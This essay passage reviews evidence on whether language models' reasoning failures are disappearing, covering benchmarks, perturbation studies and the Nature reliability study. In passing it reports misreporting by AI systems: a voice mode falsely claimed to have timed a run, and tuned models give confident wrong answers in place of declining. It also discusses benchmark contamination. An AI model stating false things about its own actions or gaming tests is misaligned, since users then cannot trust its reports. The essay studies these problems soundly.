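The argument that brittleness will disappear relies on these results and an explanation of what produced them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It noted that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Developers are still improving both. If the same training removed failures in mathematics, trick questions and unfamiliar games, it is reasonable to expect it to remove many of the remaining ones.

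Developers also report fewer errors on ordinary requests. In an OpenAI test on anonymised ChatGPT requests, reported by The Decoder, the share of answers with at least one error fell from 8.8% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 6.2% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI ran the test with maximum reasoning and web search, which many users do not use, and had other AI models grade the answers. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra made about a third as many false statements about its own abilities as GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT's voice mode, which used a different model, made this kind of error when it claimed to have timed a run.

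OpenAI also claims progress on vague requests. It described Astra as "better than previous models at making the right call" when instructions leave room for interpretation, because it fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result.

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that Sol outscored the older GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost. If that holds outside OpenAI's test, improvements reach cheaper models within months. However, the comparison does not show how often either model fails, and in the same month thezvi complained that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to work out what users wanted.

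A benchmark average can rise while a particular failure remains. If five of a test's 1,000 questions ask how many times a letter appears in a word, a model can get all five wrong and still score 99.5%. FrontierMath has no such questions, so a model could get a nearly perfect score on it and still miscount the e's in "seventeen".

The published scores are also the highest OpenAI got at any reasoning level, so a user on a low setting may see failures that the scores do not reflect. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's output might differ slightly because of its system prompt and tools.

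Models may also improve on a famous test because developers paid attention to it, as with counting the r's in "strawberry". Perturbation studies test whether the improvement carries over when researchers alter the question.

### Getting easy questions right every time

On 24 November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark for simple mistakes. They tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout.

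The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. They also solved every family when one success in several attempts was enough. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, according to Faisal, was GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.4%. It was therefore not fully consistent on about one family in thirteen, even though the researchers had selected the questions for being easy.

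Random error alone could produce a strict score close to the one Kelly and colleagues found. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four in a row right is 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 88.5%. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the models are sensitive to wording.

The breakdown of the errors is more troubling for the optimistic view. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. If longer reasoning drove much of the recent progress, it may be slow to remove these errors.

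Cheaper models were also far behind. Kelly and colleagues' most detailed comparison covered 12 models, including both leading models and faster, cheaper ones. All 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families under the lenient rule, but the weakest scored only 18.6% under the strict one. A failure can therefore be almost gone from a company's best model and still be common in the products that many people use.

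Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made "significant progress" on the test in the preceding six months, but gives no earlier scores. The benchmark may also overstate the remaining problem. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for their "Shock Value", meaning how surprising it would be for a leading model to fail, so the error rate is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If it keeps adding them, scores could stay below 100% even as such questions become harder to find.

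In a harder test on real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run the models on the same ones. For each model, they fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

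In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success. The estimates for OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. The 50% estimate was more than three quarters higher for Opus, but the 80% estimate was no higher. The uncertainty is large, since METR's range for Opus at 50% ran from under two hours to over twenty. METR later revised its set of tasks, which changed the numbers.

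The task length a model can handle shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon. At 99% reliability the odds are 99 to 1, and extending the same curve that far gives a task length of about seven seconds. This extrapolates well beyond what METR tested, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, but it illustrates why a model that handles some four-hour jobs can still fail at something that takes a person moments.

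METR's measure offers some support for the optimists, although its tasks are not edge cases and a long job gives a model more chances to go wrong than a short question does. In METR's original 2025 study, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months, so reliability was improving too. At that pace, the 80% horizon would take about two years to reach the task length that Opus 4.5 managed half the time.

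## The view that single failures are fixed and the weakness stays

In April 2026, users only had to swap "strawberry" for "cranberry" to make ChatGPT miscount letters again. Sceptics say this usually happens after a repair. They argue that a language model learns the patterns of common problems in its training text and answers a new problem by matching it to a familiar one. When a failure becomes famous, people post the question and the right answer online. Developers then train the next model on that text, deliberately or not, and it gets the question right. But they say the model still works by matching, so a slightly different question can bring the failure back.

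If this account is right, a model should succeed on the published question and fail on versions that need the same reasoning, whereas a model that had learned the method should do about equally well on both. Comparing the two tests the account only if the versions are equivalent, and much of the dispute is about whether they were.

### How many sisters Alice's brother has

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* around a question much like Borji's about the daughters and their brother. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? If the children all share the same parents, his sisters are Alice's M sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1, whatever the number of brothers. With three brothers and six sisters the answer is seven, and with four brothers and one sister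 it is two.

The researchers made four variations by changing N and M, keeping both at seven or below. They tested each model on each variation at least 30 times, through an API or on hosted copies. In some prompts they asked the model to think carefully first, and in others they allowed only the final number.

On prompts that left room for reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models were below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer. GPT-4's average is misleading because the model was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another, in 60 runs of each. Scores that extreme would have been practically impossible if it had a 48% chance of being right on every variation, so the difference was not random error.

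Nezhurina and colleagues used control questions to rule out some simple explanations. These described similar families and asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) or how many girls there are in total (M + 1), with numbers chosen so that the correct answers matched those of the original variations. Models that had failed on the original question mostly got these right, whatever the numbers, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. The original question also requires taking the brother's point of view, which the controls do not test. A model might be unreliable at that step, but this alone would not explain why its success depended on the numbers.

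Nezhurina and colleagues also found that on the variations with low scores, the most common answer was a wrong one, so asking several times and taking the majority answer would not help. They acknowledge that their variations are not very diverse.

### Training on the published question

The Alice question became public in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. The model answered nearly every variation correctly, and did equally well when Nezhurina and colleagues renamed Alice as Bob. It did far worse on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and Bob, as sceptics would predict. The researchers suspected that the published question had leaked into Claude's training data.

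To check whether leakage could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on examples generated from the original template. Its score rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most of the original variations, but it still did badly on the version with both names.

The experiment shows that leakage could have produced Claude's results, but not that it did, and a month is a short time for a new question to get into a model's training data. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also scored differently on the two versions, although both came out before the question was public, so some of the gap may come from differences between the versions.

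### Reasoning models on the Alice questions

To test reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues avoided the versions most likely to have leaked. One version they used instead replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and includes a sentence that rules out other readings. The table compares scores on this version with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

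| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A high score on hard problems did not guarantee a high score on this easy one. The scores of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, also differed widely between variations of the question. But reasoning training helped a great deal. Averaged over three versions of the question, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, while much larger models without it scored below 20%.

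OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did better still, averaging over 70% with only slight variation. Nezhurina and colleagues could not exclude contamination for these models, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. That caution is fair, but if a low score counts as evidence of weakness and a high score as possible evidence of contamination, no result from a closed model can count against the sceptical view. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a new test after the model's release.

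The study includes none of the leading models of 2026.

### School problems made from templates

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that developers have long used to compare models. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, suspected that models had seen some of its questions in training. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the questions into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers, and set conditions for each, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They then generated 50 new versions of each question and tested 25 models.

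Changing only the names changed most scores slightly, and changing the numbers changed them more. With both changed, the score of Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the range of scores on the new versions.

The researchers also made some questions harder by adding conditions. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $6 + $25 = $31. The first added condition lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. The second is a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost down to $18. Gemma2-9b-it scored 68.1% with one added condition and 41.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed at 94% or above. A lower score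 on harder questions is not brittleness, since people would also make more mistakes on them.

In a more relevant experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on 10,000 of these harder questions, each with one extra condition. As the sceptics would expect, the model improved slightly on questions of that kind but got worse on those with two extra conditions.

The evidence for drops from new names and numbers is weaker. A score of about 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and many of the drops were smaller than that. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model's score would drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant, but they concede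 that the drops would not be significant under the test that Ivanova and colleagues recommended in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts).

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because fifty versions of one question are not independent, they let each template have its own difficulty in their analysis. In this analysis, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change.

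They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so a question containing 20 and 300 scores about 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. Accounting for this difference explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change stopped being significant under all four other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried. Some small models still show a real weakness, but the results give little support to a claim about language models in general.

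### One irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues' most quoted result comes from a different change, adding an irrelevant detail to a problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since their size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

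| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The often-repeated 65% drop was Phi-3-mini's, and it was a drop of 65 percentage points from the model's score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. The reasoning models also scored lower. When a question about current prices mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview subtracted 10% and gave a total of $261.90 instead of $291.

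Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause, showing exactly which steps to take. Most of the models they highlighted did no better, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. They concluded that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. A model that has learned from school problems, where nearly every number matters, will tend to use every number it gets.

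These drops are too large for the statistical objections to explain. The main objection is that some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the team had Opus write a new clause for each of 1,000 questions, which produced 945 usable questions. On these, the models' scores dropped almost as much as in the original study.

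The team asked GPT-5.5 which of the clauses were truly irrelevant, and it accepted only 117. One of the rejected clauses said that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his total. On the accepted questions, scores fell by no more than two points, which could be chance. Opus accepted about three times as many clauses, and the drop on that set was also indistinguishable from zero.

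This is good evidence that a careless version of the test measures ambiguity as well as reasoning, but weaker evidence that the original failures were reasonable readings. The kiwi question, for example, has only one sensible answer. And because language models did the filtering, they may have rejected the clauses they tend to misread. People would need to judge the clauses to settle this.

### Common answers and rare ones

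*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) suggests why equivalent questions might differ in difficulty. A model that learned by predicting internet text should do better on tasks and answers that are common in that text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". People often use this shift online to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of two. A person who can undo one shift can undo any other, but GPT-4 did much better with 13 than with two. When given a sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

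GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when the answer was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

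The first factor is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how common the output is as text. Only one decoding fits the message exactly, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. Suppose the model rates the correct decoding as fitting ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common. Multiplying the two factors puts the wrong decoding ahead by ten to one. The researchers claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern, not that models carry out the calculation.

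The pattern also appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the steps for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also counted 30 letters in a list of 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29.

Tokenization is not a good explanation for the cipher results. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that each formed a single token, so it had information about the letters inside them.

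McCoy and colleagues claim less than many sceptics do. They argue that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them. They used simple prompts through the API and warned that the chat interface might give different results.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended on how probable the answer was, rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Whether the task was common or rare mattered much less. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words as accurately as from the first letters, although the second-letter version took far more reasoning tokens. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", a gap reappeared, and o1-preview sorted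 the words into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

Reasoning training had therefore reduced the dependence on familiar text without removing it. McCoy and colleagues suggested passing such tasks to a program, which current chatbots can do when they have a code tool. The o1-preview result is two years old, and later models may depend less on familiar text.

### Riddles with a changed detail

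An altered riddle has a correct answer that differs from the familiar one. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, it gives the answer outright, but a solver who recognises the story and recalls its ending will still answer "his mother".

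ChatGPT made this kind of mistake on the "my father's son" riddle in SlashGear's test. Song and colleagues describe the general problem as weak inhibitory control. Inhibitory control is psychologists' term for the ability to hold back a habitual response when a different one is needed. They report that language models often keep to a learned pattern after the context has changed.

More charitably, a chatbot may assume that the user misquoted the riddle, as people often do, and wanted the usual version. In that case it should say so, because otherwise the user cannot tell a sensible guess from a failure to read the question. A tester could distinguish the two by telling the model that the wording is exactly as intended.

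### A classification of reasoning failures

Song and colleagues classify failures in two ways. One is by the kind of reasoning involved. Embodied reasoning concerns physical action and space. The rest is either informal, meaning intuitive and social judgment, or formal, meaning logic, mathematics and code. The other is by the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Definition | Example from the survey |
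|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Comes from the model's design or training and affects many tasks | Earlier information interferes with recall of a later update |
| Application-specific limitation | Poor performance in one important domain | Trouble predicting how other people will behave |
| Robustness issue | Adequate performance that changes with minor variations | Sharp drops on tests about false beliefs after slight rewording |

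By these definitions, GPT-4's swings on the Alice question are a robustness issue in formal reasoning. But the categories overlap. Song and colleagues treat cognitive biases as fundamental failures that show up as robustness issues, and trace them to the training text, the model's design and human ratings. They add that a bias developers have reduced in one context often returns in another, which is close to the sceptics' main claim.

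Some of the survey's examples fit that claim well. GPT-4o and o1-mini could solve many standard tests about what other people believe, but small changes to the questions still caused errors. However, the survey is a collection of failures, so it cannot show how common they are, and many of its examples come from models that developers have since replaced.

### Higher scores on unfamiliar versions

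Scores on new versions of published questions have risen in many tests, which would be unexpected if developers were fixing only the published ones. On the Alice versions least likely to have leaked, reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones. The leading models have also improved greatly on SimpleBench's private questions and on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where memorised answers help little.

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* allows a rough check on the best models of late 2026. Three quarters of its 544 questions are variants of the other quarter, and the five best models answered at least 96% of all the questions correctly. Even a model that got every original right would need about 95% on the variants to score 96% overall, so these models cannot have done much worse on the variants than on the originals. The originals were not famous failures, however, so the check does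 not show what happens after developers fix a publicised one.

Results on logic problems with made-up terms are also evidence against simple memorisation. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 on syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". When long random strings replaced the words, GPT-5 judged every argument correctly, although it could hardly have seen those strings before. But it gave wrong explanations for 25 of these correct judgments. The researchers counted an answer as logical reasoning only if the explanation was also right. By that standard, GPT-5 did best with single words, at 93.4%, so the choice of terms still made some difference.

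*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examined what models wrote while restoring hidden parts of logical proofs. GPT-5.4's notes kept track of assumptions and of which rules could apply. The researchers took this as a strong sign that the model was not simply matching patterns, but allowed that it might only be simulating deliberation. On the hardest 50 problems, its score under strict marking was half that of the older GPT-5.2, although the difference is uncertain with so few problems.

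The evidence for contamination is similarly incomplete. Researchers have usually inferred it from a model doing better on a published question than on a similar new one. But the model could also do worse on the new question because it is harder, has larger numbers or contains an ambiguous clause. Only developers can search the training data of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Outsiders can, however, publish a question, keep several equivalent versions private, and record how models score on all of them before and after publication. If later models improved only on the published version, that would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than a single comparison made after publication.

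## The view that scaling and tuning make errors harder to predict

Early language models could not add 20 and 183, so people didn't use them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people began to trust them with sums. Such a model might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues use this example in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) to introduce the concern that as models improve, errors become rarer but may become harder to anticipate. Users can work around a weakness if they know where it is, but someone who has just seen a model do something difficult has less reason to check its answer to something easy.

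People and language models differ in what they find hard. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, AlphaGalileo's news release on the Nature study, quotes this prediction and reports that the researchers found it had not come true.

### Ranking questions by how hard people find them

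Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were OpenAI models, from the smallest GPT-3 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Ten more were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Some were base models, which have no instruction tuning, and the rest were tuned. Three sizes of LLaMA and six of BLOOM came in both forms with the same original training, which let the researchers separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

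The researchers gave the models five kinds of task. To measure difficulty, they asked people how likely an average person was to get sample questions wrong. For most tasks, they chose the countable feature that best matched these expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means that people expect 35% of others to get the question wrong.

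| Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50% |
| Geography | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city named | The largest city within 98 km of Altea | 93% |
| Science | 1,544 | People's difficulty ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37% |
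| Transforming text | 730 | Amount of text and number of edits | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

The researchers asked every question in 15 phrasings, drawn from or inspired by sources such as textbooks and exams. They used APIs or their own copies of the models, with no system prompt and as little random sampling as possible. A program sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

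### Errors on easy questions

Suppose two models each solve five of ten anagrams. One solves the five shortest, and the other solves five of mixed lengths. They are equally accurate, but only the first gives users a simple rule for when to trust it. Zhou and colleagues call this property difficulty concordance. It is highest when a model solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

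Accuracy rose as models grew and developers tuned them. Nearly all the models did worse on questions that people considered harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide to average accuracy. But the models still made mistakes on easy questions. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, after the researchers allowed for lucky guesses in multiple choice.

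The tuned models had lower difficulty concordance than the base models. This counts less against them than it might seem to, because a model that fails at all difficult tasks and most easy ones is predictable but not very useful. The early models in the addition example were predictable in this way.

"Easy" also means different things in different tasks. People expected a failure rate of about 92% even for a geography question about the cities around Toronto, one of the better-known cities in the set. A model's wrong answer to that question counts towards the finding that models fail at the easy end of the range, although most people would fail too. The errors on short anagrams and simple edits are better evidence for the researchers' claim.

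Errors that look arbitrary to a user may still follow a pattern. In 3,913 + 92, the hundreds column adds to 9 and then receives a carry from the tens. Bie and colleagues later found that borderline carries like this one were a main source of models' addition errors. Someone who knew that could predict the failure better than someone who judged the sum's difficulty by its length, but ordinary users can't be expected to know it.

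### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The second measure concerns what a model does when it cannot answer correctly. The following figures are invented to show why accuracy alone hides the change:

| Out of 100 questions | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 45 |
| Avoided | 50 | 5 |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 60% | 53% |
| Share of failures that are wrong answers | 29% | 90% |

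The later model answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers, and an answer it gives is slightly less likely to be correct.

Zhou and colleagues found this kind of shift in the real models. Avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, a tuned version from 2022, and many of the answers that replaced it were incorrect. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told Nature that models "are answering almost everything these days", a remark repeated in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

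Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions suggest that tuning caused much of the change. The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Size also mattered, since among base models the share of wrong answers rose considerably with the amount of computation used in training, even as the share of correct answers rose.

However, most of the early models' avoidance was not caution. A base model often continued the prompt with text that nobody could read as an answer, and the researchers counted this as avoidance. A wrong answer is worse for the user than irrelevant text only because the irrelevant text is obviously useless. When the tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely to explain that they did not know, which Zhou and colleagues call a positive trend. But the trend was inconsistent across models, and these explanations were too rare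 to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

Avoidance also did not rise much with difficulty. A cautious person would decline more questions as they got harder, but in most cases the models made more mistakes instead.

### Sensitivity to wording

The researchers measured sensitivity to wording by calculating how often a correct answer stays correct, and how often one that is not correct stays that way, when the phrasing changes. They averaged these two probabilities and rescaled the result so that 0 means the outcome on one phrasing doesn't help predict the outcome on another, and 100 means rephrasing never changes whether the answer is correct.

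For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly in 10 of 15 phrasings and another incorrectly in all 15. All the correct answers come from the first question, so the model also answers a randomly chosen phrasing of the same question correctly 67% of the time. Of the 20 wrong answers, 5 come from the first question, where the model gets a random phrasing wrong 33% of the time, and 15 come from the second, where it always does. The average for wrong answers is therefore 83%. The mean of 67% and 83% is 75%, which becomes 50 on the rescaled measure.

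The larger, tuned models were less sensitive to wording. The base GPT models and all the LLaMA models were very sensitive to it, even on addition, while the tuned GPT models were much more stable, though some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Some phrasings worked unusually well on hard questions but worse on easy ones, so a user who chooses a prompt by testing it on difficult problems could get more mistakes on simple ones.

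### Whether people notice the wrong answers

Unpredictable errors would matter less if users caught them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with models' answers and asked whether each answer was correct, incorrect or avoidant. Participants, most of whom were not experts, could also say they were unsure. Futurism reported that they misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time.

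The researchers were most concerned about wrong answers that people accepted as correct. These were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are easy to check. People can check an anagram by comparing the letters, even if they couldn't have solved it themselves. On difficult questions, participants often accepted wrong answers even though they could tell that the questions were hard. Real users may behave differently because, unlike the participants, they haven't been asked to look for mistakes.

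### What the Nature study establishes

The study shows that accuracy rose across these families, but no broad range of easy questions became free of error, apart from GPT-4's near-perfect results in science. Wrong answers also replaced non-answers. The title's "less reliable" refers to the remaining errors on easy questions and this shift to wrong answers. Scaling and tuning did make the models less sensitive to wording, and in that respect more reliable.

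Outside experts raised further objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya, a computational linguist, pointed out that Nature had published the study more than a year after receiving it, so it covered only models from 2023 and earlier. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data, noted that it left out o1, then two weeks old. He also doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams, addition or distances between cities. Haya tried o1-preview by hand on the study's example prompts and saw significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed.

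Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues addressed newer models by collecting examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They ran all but Llama in the companies' own chat interfaces. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has an extra m, instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1-mini and o1-preview reasoned for between 50 and more than 140 seconds and still gave wrong answers instead of declining.

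The examples show that such failures still happened in late 2024, but not how often. The researchers picked them to illustrate the problem and describe them as anecdotal. Haya's test was also informal, and its result is compatible with the examples, since o1-preview could have been much better than GPT-4 on average and still have missed "yummy".

The scores are also averages over very different tasks. A single indicator that combines results on anagrams and chemistry gives a chemist little help in deciding when to trust a model. Zhou and colleagues recommend always reporting a detailed breakdown alongside the averages.

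In some specialist fields, errors fall in recognisable places. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with the remaining mistakes concentrated in Bayesian probability (such as updating the risk that someone carries a gene after a test result) and in knowledge that is still changing. Models from different companies gave the same wrong answers on the hardest questions. A geneticist could use that pattern to decide what to check, but users without the same training might not recognise which questions are risky.

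"Reliable" can also mean consistent from one run to the next. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed at least one run entirely. The Nature study was not designed to detect this inconsistency, because it minimized random sampling and varied the wording instead.

The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on easy questions than any LLaMA model did in 2023, but they still made some on *Humanity's First Exam*. Whether models have learned to decline questions they can't answer is a separate matter.

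### Questions with no answer

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested this with altered school problems. She used a language model to generate 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had turned into templates. In 389 of them, the change made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to refuse or point out the flaw. She tested o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

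| Why the question has no answer | Recognised by the models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It relies on fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It concerns something invented | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% (Phi-4-mini: 47%) |

The gap between the first and last rows may exist because an impossible premise, unlike a missing quantity, still lets the model calculate an answer. If a problem says that Tom reads for three hours and asks how many pages he reads, the model cannot calculate the answer without his reading speed. If it says that he reads 20 pages an hour for 30 hours on Monday, the model can multiply the numbers to get 600, and has to notice separately that a day has only 24 hours. Golsefid found that on impossible premises the models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

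Being better at mathematics did not help the models recognise impossible premises. o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems and GPT-4o mini 89%, but o4-mini was no better at this task. Phi-4-mini, which solved only 72%, recognised far more of the impossible premises.

The prompt required a final numerical answer in a fixed format, which may have made the problem worse. Models might reasonably have treated an odd premise as part of the exercise. But the same requirement did not stop the models from declining to answer when information was missing, so it cannot fully explain the problem. The grading is also a weak point, because GPT-4o mini graded every response to the unanswerable questions, including its own.

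None of the four models was among the leading ones when the study came out in August 2026, and the newest dated from 2025, so the results do not show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would respond. They do show that a model can be very good at refusing one kind of unanswerable question and very bad at refusing another, so a single "refusal rate" is a poor guide for users.

### Conflicting instructions

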